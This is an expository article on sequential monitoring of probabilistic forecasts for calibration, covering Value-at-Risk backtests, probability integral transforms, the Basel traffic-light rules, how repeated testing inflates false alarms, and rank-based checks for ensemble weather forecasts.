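# Sequential monitoring of probabilistic forecasts for calibration

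## Calibrated forecasts, tests and false alarms

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for a future outcome, such as a 30% chance of rain or a whole distribution for next year's inflation, instead of a single predicted value. A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often events occur, so that events given a 5% chance occur about 5% of the time. Sequential monitoring means checking calibration again whenever a new outcome arrives and raising an alarm once the mismatch is too large to attribute to chance. Much of the work on it comes from finance, weather forecasting and macroeconomics.

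Calibration is hard to check because each forecast can be compared with only one outcome. If a forecaster gave an event a 5% chance and it happened, that alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, since events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. A forecaster has to be judged on many forecasts together, and even then a run of bad luck can make a calibrated forecaster look poor.

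### Quantiles and full distributions

Suppose a forecaster at a bank states, every evening, a figure that the next day's loss on the bank's portfolio should exceed with probability 5%. A violation is a loss greater than that figure. If tonight's figure is $2 million, a loss of $2.3 million tomorrow is a violation, but a loss of $1.9 million or a gain is not. Let p be the forecaster's stated probability of a violation, here 0.05.

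The figure is the 95% quantile of tomorrow's loss, meaning that the loss has a 95% probability of falling below it. Risk managers call it the Value-at-Risk, or VaR. Regulators tie the capital that a bank must hold to its market risk, and Engle and Manganelli (1999) explain in *CAViaR* that a bank holds too little capital if it underestimates its risk and too much if it overestimates it. Christoffersen and Pelletier point out in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (2003) that VaR covers only how often violations occur, not how large they are, so with a VaR of $2 million, a loss of $2.1 million and a loss of $200 million each count as one violation.

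Other forecasters issue the full distribution. Since 1997, the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as "fan charts", which show a range of possible paths with their probabilities. To check such a forecast, a tester looks up the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. This is called the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecaster gave a 30% chance to inflation of 2.1% or less, and inflation was 2.1%, the PIT is 0.30.

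Calibration requires the PITs to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. One outcome in ten should fall in the lowest tenth of its forecast distribution, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) explain in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that a histogram of the PITs also hints at what is wrong: a slope to one side means bias, a U shape means distributions that are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means distributions that are too wide. For the bank's 5% figure, a violation is a day on which the PIT of the loss lies above 0.95, so calibration requires only that 5% of days be violations.

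### Ideal forecasts and weaker standards

Both of these requirements concern averages over many days, so a forecaster can meet them even if every forecast is wrong. Statisticians therefore also use a stricter standard. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat each outcome as a random draw from a true distribution, which may change from day to day. They call a forecaster ideal if the forecast equals that distribution every time. For the bank, an ideal figure is one that tomorrow's loss will exceed with probability exactly 5%, given everything known tonight, whether the market is calm or in a panic.

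Engle and Manganelli give an extreme example of the gap between the two standards. A forecaster ignores the market and, on 95% of evenings, chosen at random, states a loss larger than any portfolio could suffer. On the other 5%, the forecaster states a loss so low that any outcome will exceed it. Violations then occur on 5% of days, as promised, with no pattern from one day to the next. Yet every forecast is useless, and anyone who reads it knows whether there will be a violation the next day.

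Forecasts of full distributions have the same problem. Gneiting and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster. Suppose, in the bank's case, that the true distribution of tomorrow's loss is normal with standard deviation 1 (in millions, say) around a mean μ that the forecaster knows. The forecaster tosses a coin. After heads, the forecast is an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted up by 1; after tails, the copy is shifted down by 1. Every forecast is therefore wrong. After heads, the 5% figure is about μ + 2.34, which the loss exceeds with a probability of only about 1%. After tails, it is about μ + 1.34, which the loss exceeds with a probability of about 9%, so the average probability is 5%.

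The errors cancel in this way at every probability level u. Let x be the distance above μ at which the heads forecast reaches u, so that ½{Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)} = u, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The tails forecast has the same shape one unit lower, so it reaches u at x − 1. The chance of a PIT of at most u is therefore Φ(x) after heads and Φ(x − 1) after tails. These average to u, so the PITs are exactly uniform. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes for an ideal forecaster and three flawed ones, including the unfocused forecaster, and all four PIT histograms were essentially flat.

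Whether a forecast is ideal also depends on what the forecaster is supposed to know. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) defines an ideal forecast relative to an information basis. Suppose that μ varies from day to day, following a standard normal distribution, and that a forecaster who can't see μ issues the long-run distribution of losses every evening (normal, mean 0, variance 2). That forecaster is ideal relative to an empty information basis. The 5% figure is always 2.33, but the loss exceeds it with probability of about 9% on a day when μ is 1 and below 0.1% on a day when μ is −1. Someone who sees μ can tell that the figures are poor, but the record of violations alone is never enough to show it.

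In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) tested quantile forecasts of daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann stores from Chronos-2, a widely used general-purpose forecasting model. A test that used only whether past outcomes fell above or below the forecast seldom rejected the forecasts for quantiles near the middle of the distribution. Tests that also considered whether a promotion was running, or whether the day was a Saturday, rejected them far more often. Antonov and colleagues also prove that a test with coarser information keeps its promised false alarm rate but cannot systematically gather evidence of a fault that only finer information would reveal.

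Arnold and colleagues cite a theorem of Gneiting and Resin that applies when a forecaster predicts one step ahead using only past outcomes. In that case, if the PITs are uniform whatever the earlier PITs were, users can take each forecast at face value. The implication fails for most forecasters because they use other information, such as the physical models that weather services run or the dozens of other series that economists consult. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2017) addresses this by judging each forecaster against rival forecasters' information as well as its own.

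Ideal forecasts always have uniform PITs and the promised violation rate. A forecaster who clearly lacks either property is therefore not ideal, but one can have both and still be far from ideal.

### A test of the 5% figure

Suppose the bank now wants to judge its forecaster on the last 250 trading days, roughly one year. A backtest is a test of past forecasts, made once on a sample of a length fixed beforehand. It starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data give strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the forecasts are ideal. Nobody can check this directly, because the true quantile is never observed, but anyone can count the violations. If the forecasts are ideal, each day brings a violation with probability 0.05, independently of the other days, so the number of violations in 250 days follows a binomial distribution with mean 12.5.

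The tester then picks a critical value, the number of violations at which to reject the null hypothesis. Under ideal forecasts, 19 or more violations in 250 days occur with probability 4.7%, so a bank that rejects at 19 has a 4.7% chance of rejecting an ideal forecaster. This mistake is called a type I error, or false alarm. Testers usually keep its probability at or below 5%, which rules out 18 as a critical value here because an ideal forecaster reaches 18 violations almost 8% of the time.

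The power of the test is the probability that it catches forecasts that really are bad. It depends on how bad they are and on how much data the tester has:

| Days in the backtest | Reject at this many violations | Type I error | Power if the true violation rate is 7% | Power if the true violation rate is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 16% | 55% |
| 250 | 19 | 4.7% | 39% | 92% |

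Almost half the time, a test on 100 days of data misses a forecaster whose figures fail twice as often as promised. A test on a full year of data seldom misses such a forecaster, but it usually misses one with a true failure rate of 7%. Small samples can also cause false alarms. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, drew samples of only ten outcomes from a perfectly calibrated model, and in some of them the model looked overconfident by chance.

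The test in the table rejects only when violations are too frequent. Valentin recommends such one-sided tests where caution does no harm, for example when a robot overestimates its uncertainty near a cliff edge. A bank for which excess capital is costly might also want to reject when there are very few violations.

A test has power only against particular faults. A forecaster who draws random numbers produces violations with the same distribution as an ideal forecaster, so the backtest above rejects the random forecaster 4.7% of the time, however long it has been forecasting this way. The backtest rejects the unfocused forecaster at the same rate. Counting violations also ignores their timing. Christoffersen and Pelletier cite the VaR forecasts of six large US banks, which had fewer violations than expected and would have passed a test for too many. But the violations were large and appeared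 to cluster in time and across banks, and heavy losses in quick succession can bankrupt an institution.

### What a monitor adds

A backtest evaluates forecasts once, over a single past period. Arnold and colleagues show why this can be a problem, using the example of a weather forecaster who updates a prediction model and plans to check a year of PITs at the end of the year. Halfway through, the forecaster notices a strong bias. An ordinary test is not valid then, because the forecaster chose when to test after seeing the data. If the forecaster waits instead, the bias may change direction in the second half of the year, and the full year's PITs can look uniform even though the forecasts were poor throughout.

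A monitoring procedure removes the dilemma. It gives a decision at every time point on whether to raise an alarm, while limiting the probability that calibrated forecasts ever trigger one. Rerunning the 250-day backtest every evening would not limit this probability, because each rerun adds to the chance of a false alarm.

A monitor also shows when calibration failed. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, monitored monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Their Bayesian vector autoregressions, models that forecast several economic series jointly, were overconfident. The failures were concentrated in the global financial crisis in the United States and in the post-pandemic surge in inflation in the euro area.

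The date of an alarm marks when the evidence became sufficient, which can be well after the fault began. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) monitored forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds value-at-risk, for the NASDAQ Composite stock index from January 2005. For forecasts built on the normal distribution, the paper's new monitor reached its strictest threshold on trading day 363, while three competing monitors reached the same threshold on days 480, 541 and 714.

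Banks and their regulators are the most obvious users of sequential monitoring, since they receive new risk forecasts every trading day and can still act on a warning. Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026), in *Systemic Risk Surveillance*, designed their monitors for both and tested them on large US banks through the financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the recent tariff turmoil. Other likely users are weather services, which issue forecasts daily or hourly, and central banks, which publish inflation forecasts on a fixed schedule and use them to set policy. Companies that run prediction models inside other systems are a newer group. Antonov and colleagues have retailers' stock decisions in mind, while Valentin is thinking of autonomous vehicles and medical monitors.

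Whoever the user is, the designer of a monitor has to specify what is known about the data if the forecasts are calibrated and how long the bound on false alarms holds.

If forecasts of the 5% figure are ideal, a violation occurs with 5% probability in each period, independently of other periods and whatever the market does. The designer therefore needs no model of losses, and can simulate as many histories with ideal forecasts as the calculation of a critical value requires. Some other risk measures lack this property. For the average loss of one bank while the market is in distress, Dimitriadis and Hoga found that the natural quantity to monitor does not have a fully known distribution even when the forecasts are correct, so they had to construct a different quantity.

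An ordinary backtest limits the error at a single date. Dimitriadis and Hoga fix a monitoring horizon of n time points and hold the probability of any false alarm within it, the accumulated type I error, to a chosen level α. Arnold, Grob, Antonov and their colleagues set no end date and bound the error however long monitoring lasts. Dimitriadis and Hoga object that tests with an unlimited guarantee are often too conservative, meaning that they raise false alarms less often than α allows and lose power as a result. A fixed horizon lets the designer use almost all of α, but the guarantee ends at time point n, and a bank that wants to continue has to begin a new monitoring period with a new allowance for error.

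## Why a backtest repeated every day rejects sound forecasts

A backtest and a monitoring procedure can apply the same statistic to the same data and still differ in what they guarantee. Let Z_T be a statistic, computed on day T, that gets larger as the forecasts look worse, and let c be its critical value. Dimitriadis and Hoga state the two guarantees formally. If the forecasts are ideal, a classical backtest at level α satisfies

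lim P(Z_T > c) ≤ α as T → ∞,

while a monitoring procedure satisfies

P(Z_T > c for at least one T from m to n) ≤ α.

The monitor's guarantee covers every date from m, when the first full window of data is complete, to the end of the horizon n. It also holds at the bank's sample size, whereas the backtest's guarantee is asymptotic and may not be exact for 250 days.

A small sample alone can make a backtest reject sound forecasts more often than intended. Olmo and Pouliot (2008), in *Early Detection Techniques for Market Risk Failure*, describe the standard VaR backtests, which Kupiec and Christoffersen proposed in the 1990s, as large-sample approximations. Kupiec's test statistic is the number of violations in T days minus the expected number pT, divided by √(Tp(1 − p)). For large T it is approximately standard normal, so a tester who accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a sound forecast rejects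 when the statistic lies outside ±1.96. With p = 1% and T = 100, the tester rejects at three or more violations, which an ideal forecaster has with probability 7.9%.

Exact binomial probabilities, like those in the 250-day test of the 5% figure, remove this error for a test run on a single date, but they don't correct for repeating the test every day.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose the bank reruns its 250-day backtest every evening on the latest 250 days. The reruns on days 250, 500, 750 and so on share no data. Violations of ideal forecasts are independent from day to day, so the results of these reruns are independent too. If each rejects an ideal forecaster with probability q, the forecaster passes the first j of them with probability (1 − q)^j.

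For the test of the 5% figure, q is 4.7%. The forecaster's chance of a clean record is then 79% after five years, 62% after ten and just under half after fifteen. This chance goes to zero over time for any q above zero, so a stricter test only postpones the false alarm. The evening reruns include these yearly tests and add every day in between, so the true chance of a clean record can only be lower.

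A bank could instead test its whole record every evening, but this would not protect a sound forecaster, even though the estimated violation rate gets more accurate as the record grows. In *Monitoring Structural Change*, Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) studied the same problem for economists who check, each time new data arrive, whether a statistical relationship still holds. They showed that an ordinary test used this way will report a nonexistent break with probability one.

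A backtest repeated every day eventually rejects sound forecasts because of the law of the iterated logarithm. Let S_T be the sum of T independent observations, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. |S_T| is typically around √T, but by this law it keeps returning to the neighbourhood of √(2T log log T) as T grows. An ordinary 5% test rejects when |S_T| exceeds 1.96√T. Because log log T has no upper limit, |S_T| must eventually exceed that threshold, or any other fixed multiple of √T.

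The logarithm of a logarithm grows extremely slowly, so a bank cannot judge from this theorem alone how likely a false rejection is over a few years. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this probability for finite numbers of tests. The table combines their figures, as reported in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, with others from *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Each row gives the chance of at least one false rejection when a tester applies a 5% test at equal intervals to all the data so far.

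| Number of tests | Normally distributed data | Yes-or-no data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 14.2% | |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | |

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, about twice the figure in the table. The error grows more slowly here because each test reuses the data of the one before, so a sound forecaster who has just passed will probably pass again. For the same reason, each test can use a less strict level than the 0.5% that a Bonferroni correction would require. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's result that a level of 1.07% for each of ten tests keeps the overall error at 5%.

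The yes-or-no column starts low because a short record of this kind can hardly look extreme. Even five heads in a row from a fair coin have a two-sided probability of 6.25%, too high for a 5% test to reject. A short record can look extreme, however, when violations are rare. If p is 1%, a sound forecaster has only a 4.9% chance of any violation in the first five days, so an exact one-sided 5% test that starts on day one rejects at the first violation in that period.

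In the normal column, the chance that a sound forecast passes every test falls from 81% after 10 tests to 63% after 100 and 47% after 1,000. The decline is slow because new data have to outweigh an ever longer record. A rolling window drops old data, so false alarms continue at a roughly constant rate. In the long run, a bank that tests on rolling windows every evening is therefore more likely to reject a sound forecast than one that tests its whole record.

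### The Basel traffic light

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets banks calculate capital requirements with their own risk models if the models pass a backtest. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets out the current version, in which the supervisor counts violations of a 1% VaR over 250 days. A sound model produces 2.5 violations on average. Up to four violations put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The multiplier on the bank's capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone.

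The amber zone begins at the smallest number of violations for which a sound model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many or fewer. That number is five, where the probability is 95.88%. Because five itself counts as amber, a sound model is flagged with probability 10.8%, about twice the 5% that the 95% threshold suggests. If the Committee had started the zone at six, the error would have been 4.1%, but a model with twice the promised rate of violations would have stayed green 62% of the time instead of 44%.

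Over four separate years, a sound model has about a 37% chance (1 − 0.892⁴) of landing in the amber zone or worse at least once. Checking the count every day raises that chance further. The right-hand column below gives the probability that a sound model has at least five violations in some run of 250 consecutive days.

| Years of 250 trading days | One count at the end of each year | A count every day |
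| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | 29% | 47% |
| 4 | 37% | 59% |

A daily count over the past year can detect clusters of violations that calendar-year counts split between two years. Three violations in November and two in February leave both calendar years green, but a window from one summer to the next contains all five. After the first year, a sound model that has passed every daily count so far has about a 22% chance of failing at least one within the next year, twice the 10.8% chance of failing a single annual count.

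The problem also arises when supervisors count less often than daily. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) prescribed a formal count every quarter over the latest twelve months. Successive counts share nine months of data, so the false alarm probability falls between the two columns. The binomial figures are also based on a single series of losses, but the current rules count violations separately for the bank's actual losses and for the losses it would have made with fixed positions, and use the larger number. If the VaR forecast is sound for either series, using the larger count can only add false alarms.

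Insurers face a similar problem within a single backtest. Under Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules for insurers, VaR covers losses over a whole year, and a violation should occur once in 200 years. Nobody has enough data to test that directly, so testers often use a rolling horizon of overlapping one-year periods. Loois, in *Backtesting Solvency II value-at-risk models using a rolling horizon*, found that a rolling horizon substantially raises the probability of finding an extreme event, and that testers who do not correct for this can reject sound models.

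The Basel Committee conceded in 1996 that no threshold for its count of violations would flag every bad model without also flagging many good ones, and it introduced the amber zone for results that could come from either kind of model. A supervisor who sees five violations is supposed to ask the bank for more information before acting. Still, the current rules provide for a higher capital requirement throughout the amber zone, so a false alarm can cost the bank money. A sound model has only about a 0.03% chance of reaching the red zone, which starts at ten violations in a year, so even four annual counts produce a false red-zone alarm only about once in a thousand cases.

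The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires daily backtesting of individual trading desks. It allows a desk up to 12 violations of its 1% VaR in the latest twelve months, and up to 30 of its 2.5% VaR. A desk that exceeds either limit has to switch to the regulator's standard formula. A sound model has about two chances in a million of exceeding the limit of 12 in any one count, so repeating the count daily adds little risk of rejecting it. But such a loose limit gives the test low power. According to the Committee's binomial table, a desk whose losses exceed the 1% VaR on 5% of days would pass a given count 52% of the time.

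### Which error to bound

The Basel rules show two ways to handle repeated testing. A supervisor can accept frequent false alarms, or set a limit so high that they almost never happen. A designer who wants something in between can choose the false alarm probability and work out the threshold from it, but has to decide what that probability refers to.

Bounding the error of each test separately is reasonable when every test leads to its own decision and a false alarm has only minor consequences, such as a phone call to the risk department. This choice allows the lowest threshold and so the quickest detection, but it produces a steady stream of false alarms, which users may learn to ignore.

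Engineers who monitor production processes with control charts usually specify the average run length instead, which is the average number of observations until an alarm. This suits a process that runs indefinitely, where someone can inspect the machine after each alarm and restart the chart. In *Multi-purpose open-end monitoring procedures for multivariate observations*, Holmes, Kojadinovic and Verhoijsen consider the main drawback of this approach to be that an alarm is certain eventually, even if nothing has changed. The average also doesn't show how early a false alarm may come. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate of one per 1,000 days, a sound forecaster has a 22% chance of receiving at least one within the first 250 days and a 63% chance within 1,000.

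Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, bound the probability of a false alarm within a window of fixed length, such as 30 days, no matter when the window begins. They call this probability the sequential family-wise error rate. Their monitors search smartphone data for sudden changes in patients' behaviour and run until they find one. The number of tests therefore isn't known in advance, but clinicians can say how many false alarms they will tolerate in a month.

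To find the threshold, Martin and colleagues generated many artificial histories in which nothing changes and recorded the most extreme daily result in each window. For a 10% error rate, they chose the threshold that this result crosses in 10% of the histories. They compared this method with three simpler rules over windows of 7 and 14 days. Testing at 5% every day gave too many false alarms, especially over 14 days. The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections often gave fewer false alarms than the target but missed many more real changes, because both ignore the overlap between one day's data and the next.

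The simulation covers only the first window after an initial period of data collection, although the guarantee is supposed to hold for all later windows. Martin and colleagues found that the threshold barely changed when the initial period lasted 30, 60 or 100 days, which gives some support for using it in later windows. They then applied the method to a study of 41 adolescents and young adults with unstable moods, allowing a 20% error rate per week, at which a participant whose behaviour never changed would trigger a false alarm about once a month.

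The per-window error is closely related to the average run length. Both fix a rate of false alarms, and at any constant rate a false alarm eventually becomes certain. The per-window error is easier for users to interpret and suits monitoring that has no natural end and where responding to an alarm takes little effort. It suits a regulator who penalises banks after an alarm poorly, because even a sound bank would eventually be penalised.

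The accumulated error is the more natural quantity for such a regulator. One option is to bound it indefinitely, so that a sound forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever receiving an alarm. The law of the iterated logarithm then rules out a constant threshold for a test on a growing sample, so the threshold has to rise over time. In the procedure of Holmes and colleagues, it rises as a power of the sample size. They prove that the exponent has to exceed 3/2, since a false alarm is certain at exactly 3/2, and they use 1.501 in practice. Wang recommends e-processes, which are running measures of evidence, to regulators who want to look at the data whenever they like. Any such guarantee has to reserve some of the 5% for later tests that may never be run, which causes the loss of statistical power that Dimitriadis and Hoga object to.

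The other option is to bound the accumulated error over a fixed horizon, as clinical trials do. The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, for example, planned five analyses and used a stricter level at each to keep the overall error at its target. The horizon must be fixed before the data arrive, and a longer one requires a higher critical value, which delays detection. If monitoring restarts after each horizon, error still accumulates, but more slowly. Four consecutive periods with a 5% error each give a sound forecaster an 18.5% chance of at least one alarm.

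A fixed horizon also lets the designer choose how to divide the type I error probability among the analyses. *Sequential Analysis* compares two common rules for a trial with three analyses. Pocock's rule rejects if the standardised result exceeds 2.289 at any analysis. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires 3.471 at the first, 2.454 at the second and 2.004 at the third, which makes early rejection hard but leaves the final analysis nearly as powerful as an ordinary test. A bank that fears a sudden failure in the first months would prefer a rule closer to Pocock's.

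Fixed-horizon monitors can still have the small-sample problem of ordinary backtests. Chu and colleagues controlled the accumulated error only in the limit of large samples. Hoga and Demetrescu (2023), in *Monitoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecasts*, derived exact distributions for finite samples. In the paper's *Electronic Companion*, they warn that large-sample approximations are a poor guide when the sample is short relative to the VaR level p, as with a 1% VaR, where only two or three violations are expected in a year.

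## Turning forecasts and outcomes into a series with a known distribution

The designer of a monitor has to set its critical value before the first outcome arrives, which requires knowing how the monitored series is distributed when the forecasts are ideal. The distribution of the losses is unknown and changes from day to day, so designers replace each loss with a number that describes where it fell relative to its forecast. If the forecasts are ideal, this number can have the same distribution every day, whatever the distribution of the losses.

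### Violations

Let I_t equal 1 if day t brings a violation and 0 otherwise, and let "the past" stand for everything the forecaster knows on the evening before day t. If the figures are ideal,

P(I_t = 1 | past) = p for every t.

Averaging over all possible pasts gives P(I_t = 1) = p, because the average of a constant is the constant. Independence takes one more step. Pick an earlier day s. By the evening before day t, the forecaster already knows whether day s brought a violation, so I_s is part of the past and

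P(I_s = 1 and I_t = 1) = E[I_s · P(I_t = 1 | past)] = E[I_s · p] = p².

The same step gives the probabilities of longer patterns. For example, a violation, then a day without one, then another violation has probability p(1 − p)p. The record of violations therefore behaves like repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

The proof requires no assumption about how losses behave. Suppose losses are normal with a standard deviation of $1 million in calm markets and $3 million in turbulent ones, and that every violation sets off a month of turbulence, so large losses cluster. An ideal forecaster states a 5% figure of $1.64 million on calm evenings and $4.93 million on turbulent ones. The chance of a violation is 5% in both cases, so a violation today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. A forecaster who states $1.64 million every evening has violations on 5% of calm days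 and 29% of turbulent days. Because turbulence follows violations, this forecaster's violations cluster.

The proof relies on three conditions. The past must include the record of earlier violations, but it need not include all other information about the market. The loss must have a continuous distribution, or there may be no figure that it exceeds with probability exactly p. And each outcome must arrive before the forecaster issues the next forecast, so independence can fail for overlapping forecasts several days ahead.

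Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, credits the idea to Christoffersen, who showed in the 1990s that when forecast intervals are ideal, whether each outcome falls inside its interval is independent over time.

If violations are independent and have the same probability p every day, every arrangement of a given number of them is equally likely, so many questions about the record can be answered by counting. Hoga and Demetrescu use this to find the distribution of the gap between neighbouring violations. If there are s violations in k days, a gap lasts exactly d days with probability C(k − d, s − 1)/C(k, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 12 violations in 250 days, the probability of a one-day gap, meaning violations on consecutive days, is 12/250, or 4.8%. The formula doesn't depend on p, so the gaps provide evidence about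 clustering that is separate from the evidence about frequency.

### Probability integral transforms

For a forecast of the whole distribution, the corresponding series consists of the PITs. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's loss is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the loss turns out to be 3.29, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable falls below that point with probability 0.95, so the PIT is 0.95. The PIT would have been 0.69 for a loss of 1 and 0.16 for a gain of 2.

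The PIT is at most u exactly when the outcome is no larger than the forecast's u-quantile. If the forecast is ideal, this happens with probability u given the past, for every u between 0 and 1, so the PIT is uniform. Its distribution doesn't depend on the past, so the PITs are independent by the same argument as for the violations.

Rosenblatt (1952), in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, showed how to turn any group of variables with a joint density, however they depend on each other, into independent uniform variables. The transformation replaces the first variable with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, the third with its cumulative probability given the first two, and so on. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, applied this to outcomes on successive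 days, where the conditional distributions are the forecasts that an ideal forecaster issues one day ahead.

Their proof also shows what happens when a forecast is wrong. Let f_t be the true density of day t's outcome given the past, and g_t the forecast density. The joint density of the PITs, at the point that corresponds to outcomes y_1, …, y_n, is

[f_1(y_1)/g_1(y_1)] × … × [f_n(y_n)/g_n(y_n)].

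With ideal forecasts every ratio is 1, so the joint density of the PITs is 1 and they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If a forecast gives too little probability to some range of outcomes, the ratio there is above 1 and too many PITs fall in the corresponding range. Forecasts that understate the probability of large losses, for example, produce too many PITs near 1.

PITs can be uniform without being independent. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 daily returns from a model in which large moves tend to follow large moves, and evaluated forecasts on the last 4,000. Forecasting the standard normal distribution every day gave the right long-run variance but the wrong shape, and the PIT histogram had a bump in the middle and rose at both ends. They then estimated the long-run distribution of returns from the first 4,000 days and used it as the forecast for each remaining day.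 The histogram was now almost flat, but the squared distances of the PITs from their average were still correlated from one day to the next, because the forecasts ignored changes in volatility. A monitor that checks only whether the PITs are uniform would miss this dependence.

A PIT shows which quantiles of the forecast the outcome exceeded. For example, a PIT of 0.97 means that the loss exceeded the 95% quantile but not the 99% quantile. PITs therefore allow stricter checks than violations of a single quantile, but they require the forecaster to forecast a whole distribution.

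### Discrete outcomes and yes/no events

PITs are not uniform when a single outcome has positive probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a dry day and spreads the other 40% over different amounts of rain. The cumulative probability of zero rain is 0.6, so a dry day has a PIT of 0.6 and no day can have a lower one, even if the forecast is ideal.

The remedy is to spread these PITs out at random. For a forecast F and outcome y, Arnold and colleagues define the randomised PIT as

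Z = F(y−) + V · [F(y) − F(y−)],

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of an outcome strictly below y, and V is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of everything else. On a dry day, Z is a random number between 0 and 0.6. On a wet day it is the ordinary PIT, which lies between 0.6 and 1. If the forecast is ideal, Z lands in the lower range 60% of the time and is evenly spread within each range, so it is uniform overall. For a continuous outcome, F(y−) equals F(y), and V has no effect.

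The randomised PIT also solves a problem with yes/no events whose forecast probability changes. A bank's VaR forecaster states the same violation probability every day, but a rain forecaster may state 10% today and 70% tomorrow. Even if the rain forecasts are ideal, the distribution of the number of rainy days depends on every probability the forecaster will state during the monitoring period, which nobody knows at the start.

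A natural statistic is the number of events minus the sum of the stated probabilities. Over 250 days of ideal 10% forecasts its standard deviation is 4.7, while over 250 days of ideal 50% forecasts it is 7.9. A threshold that suits the first forecaster would therefore produce far too many false alarms for the second. Simulating the stated probabilities to set a threshold would require a model of both the weather and the forecaster, because tomorrow's probability may depend on today's weather and on whatever else the forecaster consults.

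With an event coded as 1 and its absence as 0, the randomised PIT turns a stated probability π and its outcome into a number Z. Z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 − π if the event does not happen, and between 1 − π and 1 if it does. A 10% forecast of rain gives a value between 0 and 0.9 on a dry day and between 0.9 and 1 on a rainy one. If the event has probability π given the past, Z is uniform on [0, 1] given the past, whatever π is. The Zs are then independent and uniform for every possible path of stated probabilities, so the designer can simulate the series on the first day with ordinary random numbers.

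Reducing each forecast and outcome to Z loses some information. A Z of 0.7 could come from a rainy day after a 50% forecast or from a dry day after a 10% forecast, and a monitor that uses only Z can't tell them apart. The alarms also depend partly on random draws, so two people who monitor the same forecasts may get alarms on different days. A sensible rule is to fix the draws before monitoring begins, so that a forecaster who dislikes an alarm can't draw again.

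### Ranks for ensemble forecasts

Weather centres often issue an ensemble, typically 20 to 50 runs of the same physical model from slightly different starting conditions. The corresponding series consists of each outcome's rank among the runs. With 50 runs, a temperature below all of them has rank 1 and one above all of them has rank 51.

The null hypothesis is that the outcome behaves like one more run of the model. The outcome and the runs are then exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Each of the 51 ranks therefore has probability 1/51, whatever the distribution of temperatures. Arnold and colleagues show that the ranks of one-step forecasts are also independent if each rank is uniform given the earlier ones. When the outcome ties with some of the runs, the tester picks its rank at random from the ranks they share. For example, if 30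 of the 50 runs predict no rain and the day is dry, the tester picks a rank from 1 to 31.

Ranks alone are too coarse to check a 1% figure, because even the most extreme high result, an outcome above all 50 runs, has a probability of about 2% under the null hypothesis.

*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) extends ranks to forecasts of many quantities at once, such as wind speeds across a map of Europe. The tester chooses a function that turns a map into a single number, such as the average or variance of wind speed across the map. The tester then applies the function to the observed map and to every run, and ranks the observed number among those from the runs. Exchangeability makes this rank uniform for any such function, so the choice affects only which faults the ranks can reveal.

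Some functions provide almost no information about calibration. One earlier proposal scores each map by counting the maps whose values are no higher at any location. With many locations, hardly any map is lower than another everywhere, so most maps tie. Allen and colleagues point out that breaking these ties at random produces a flat histogram almost regardless of how good the forecasts are.

### Expected shortfall and cumulative violations

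Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss on days when the loss exceeds VaR, is harder to handle because the size of the losses matters. Statisticians usually test a risk forecast with an identification function, which depends on the forecast and the outcome and has an expected value of zero only if the forecast is correct. For VaR, this function is I_t − p, which takes two values with known probabilities. To test ES together with VaR, one can use I_t × (loss − ES forecast), which is zero on ordinary days and equals the forecast error on violation days. Its mean is zero if both forecasts are correct, but the rest of its distribution depends on the shape of the tail.

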